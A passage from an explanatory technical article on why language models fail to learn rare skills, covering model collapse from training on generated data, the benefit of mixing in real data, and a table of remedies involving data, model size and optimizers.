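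Raising the sampling temperature does not by itself restore what is missing. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the language model OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to write text as varied as its training data. At that temperature, the text was worse and still did not match the real distribution.

Dohmatob and colleagues observed the loss of skills in a transformer that calculated the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For random pairs, these divisors follow a power law with a = 2. When trained on another model's answers, the transformer failed to learn some of the divisors that it learned from correct data. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B repeatedly, each time on Wikipedia passages that the previous version had completed. The first set of generated passages was still somewhat useful, but the second was much less useful.

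Mixing in 2% of original text considerably reduced the damage. In the paper's theory, real data eventually restores the normal decline in error, but only after a long plateau. With k = 1,000 and a = 1.5, the plateau lasts until a mixture with 2% real data contains about 1.6 million examples. By then 32,000 of them are real, and the model does about as well as it would with those alone.

A developer can also collect real examples of the missing skills, but these should begin where the generated data ends. If the generated data ends at rank k and the real examples begin at rank 2k, the skills in between remain missing. Dohmatob and colleagues call such real data worthless because the error still levels off. At a = 1.5, however, the error would level off at 29% of its value without the real examples, so they could still be well worth having.

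These results apply to generated data that imitates the original distribution. Gu and colleagues made rare facts more frequent by adding short biographical lines, which a model could also write. The effect of generated data on rare facts depends on whether someone has chosen what it covers.

### Changing the data, the model or the optimizer

The table matches common symptoms with the remedies most likely to help.

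| Observation | Likely obstacle | What to change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill needs about the same number of examples however rare it is | Too few exposures | Oversample it or add new examples | Overfitting if the examples repeat |
| Rare items lag although most batches contain them | Small share of the gradient | Use Adam or Muon | Little benefit with small batches |
| The number of examples needed rises steeply as the skill becomes rarer | Capacity or interference | Use a larger model, shorter statements or fewer competing facts | More computation, or loss of the facts removed |
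| Performance stays flat on problems that combine skills | Too many unknown skills at once | Start with shorter problems or sample unevenly | The rarest skills take longer to finish |
| The model succeeds once in many attempts | Correct solutions are rare in its output | Use reinforcement learning that favours rare solutions | Someone must be able to check answers |

Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15 for how the critical frequency falls as models grow. As a rough estimate, doubling a fact's frequency should help about as much as making the model 1.8 times larger, and tripling it about as much as making the model 2.6 times larger. For a known set of facts, changing the data is usually far cheaper than training a larger model.

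But developers can only oversample or rephrase examples of a skill that someone has identified. A larger model or a better optimizer can also help with the many rare skills that nobody has listed. Small models are a poor guide to what larger ones can learn, so a developer who chooses a training mixture by testing it on a small model might leave out data that a large one needs.
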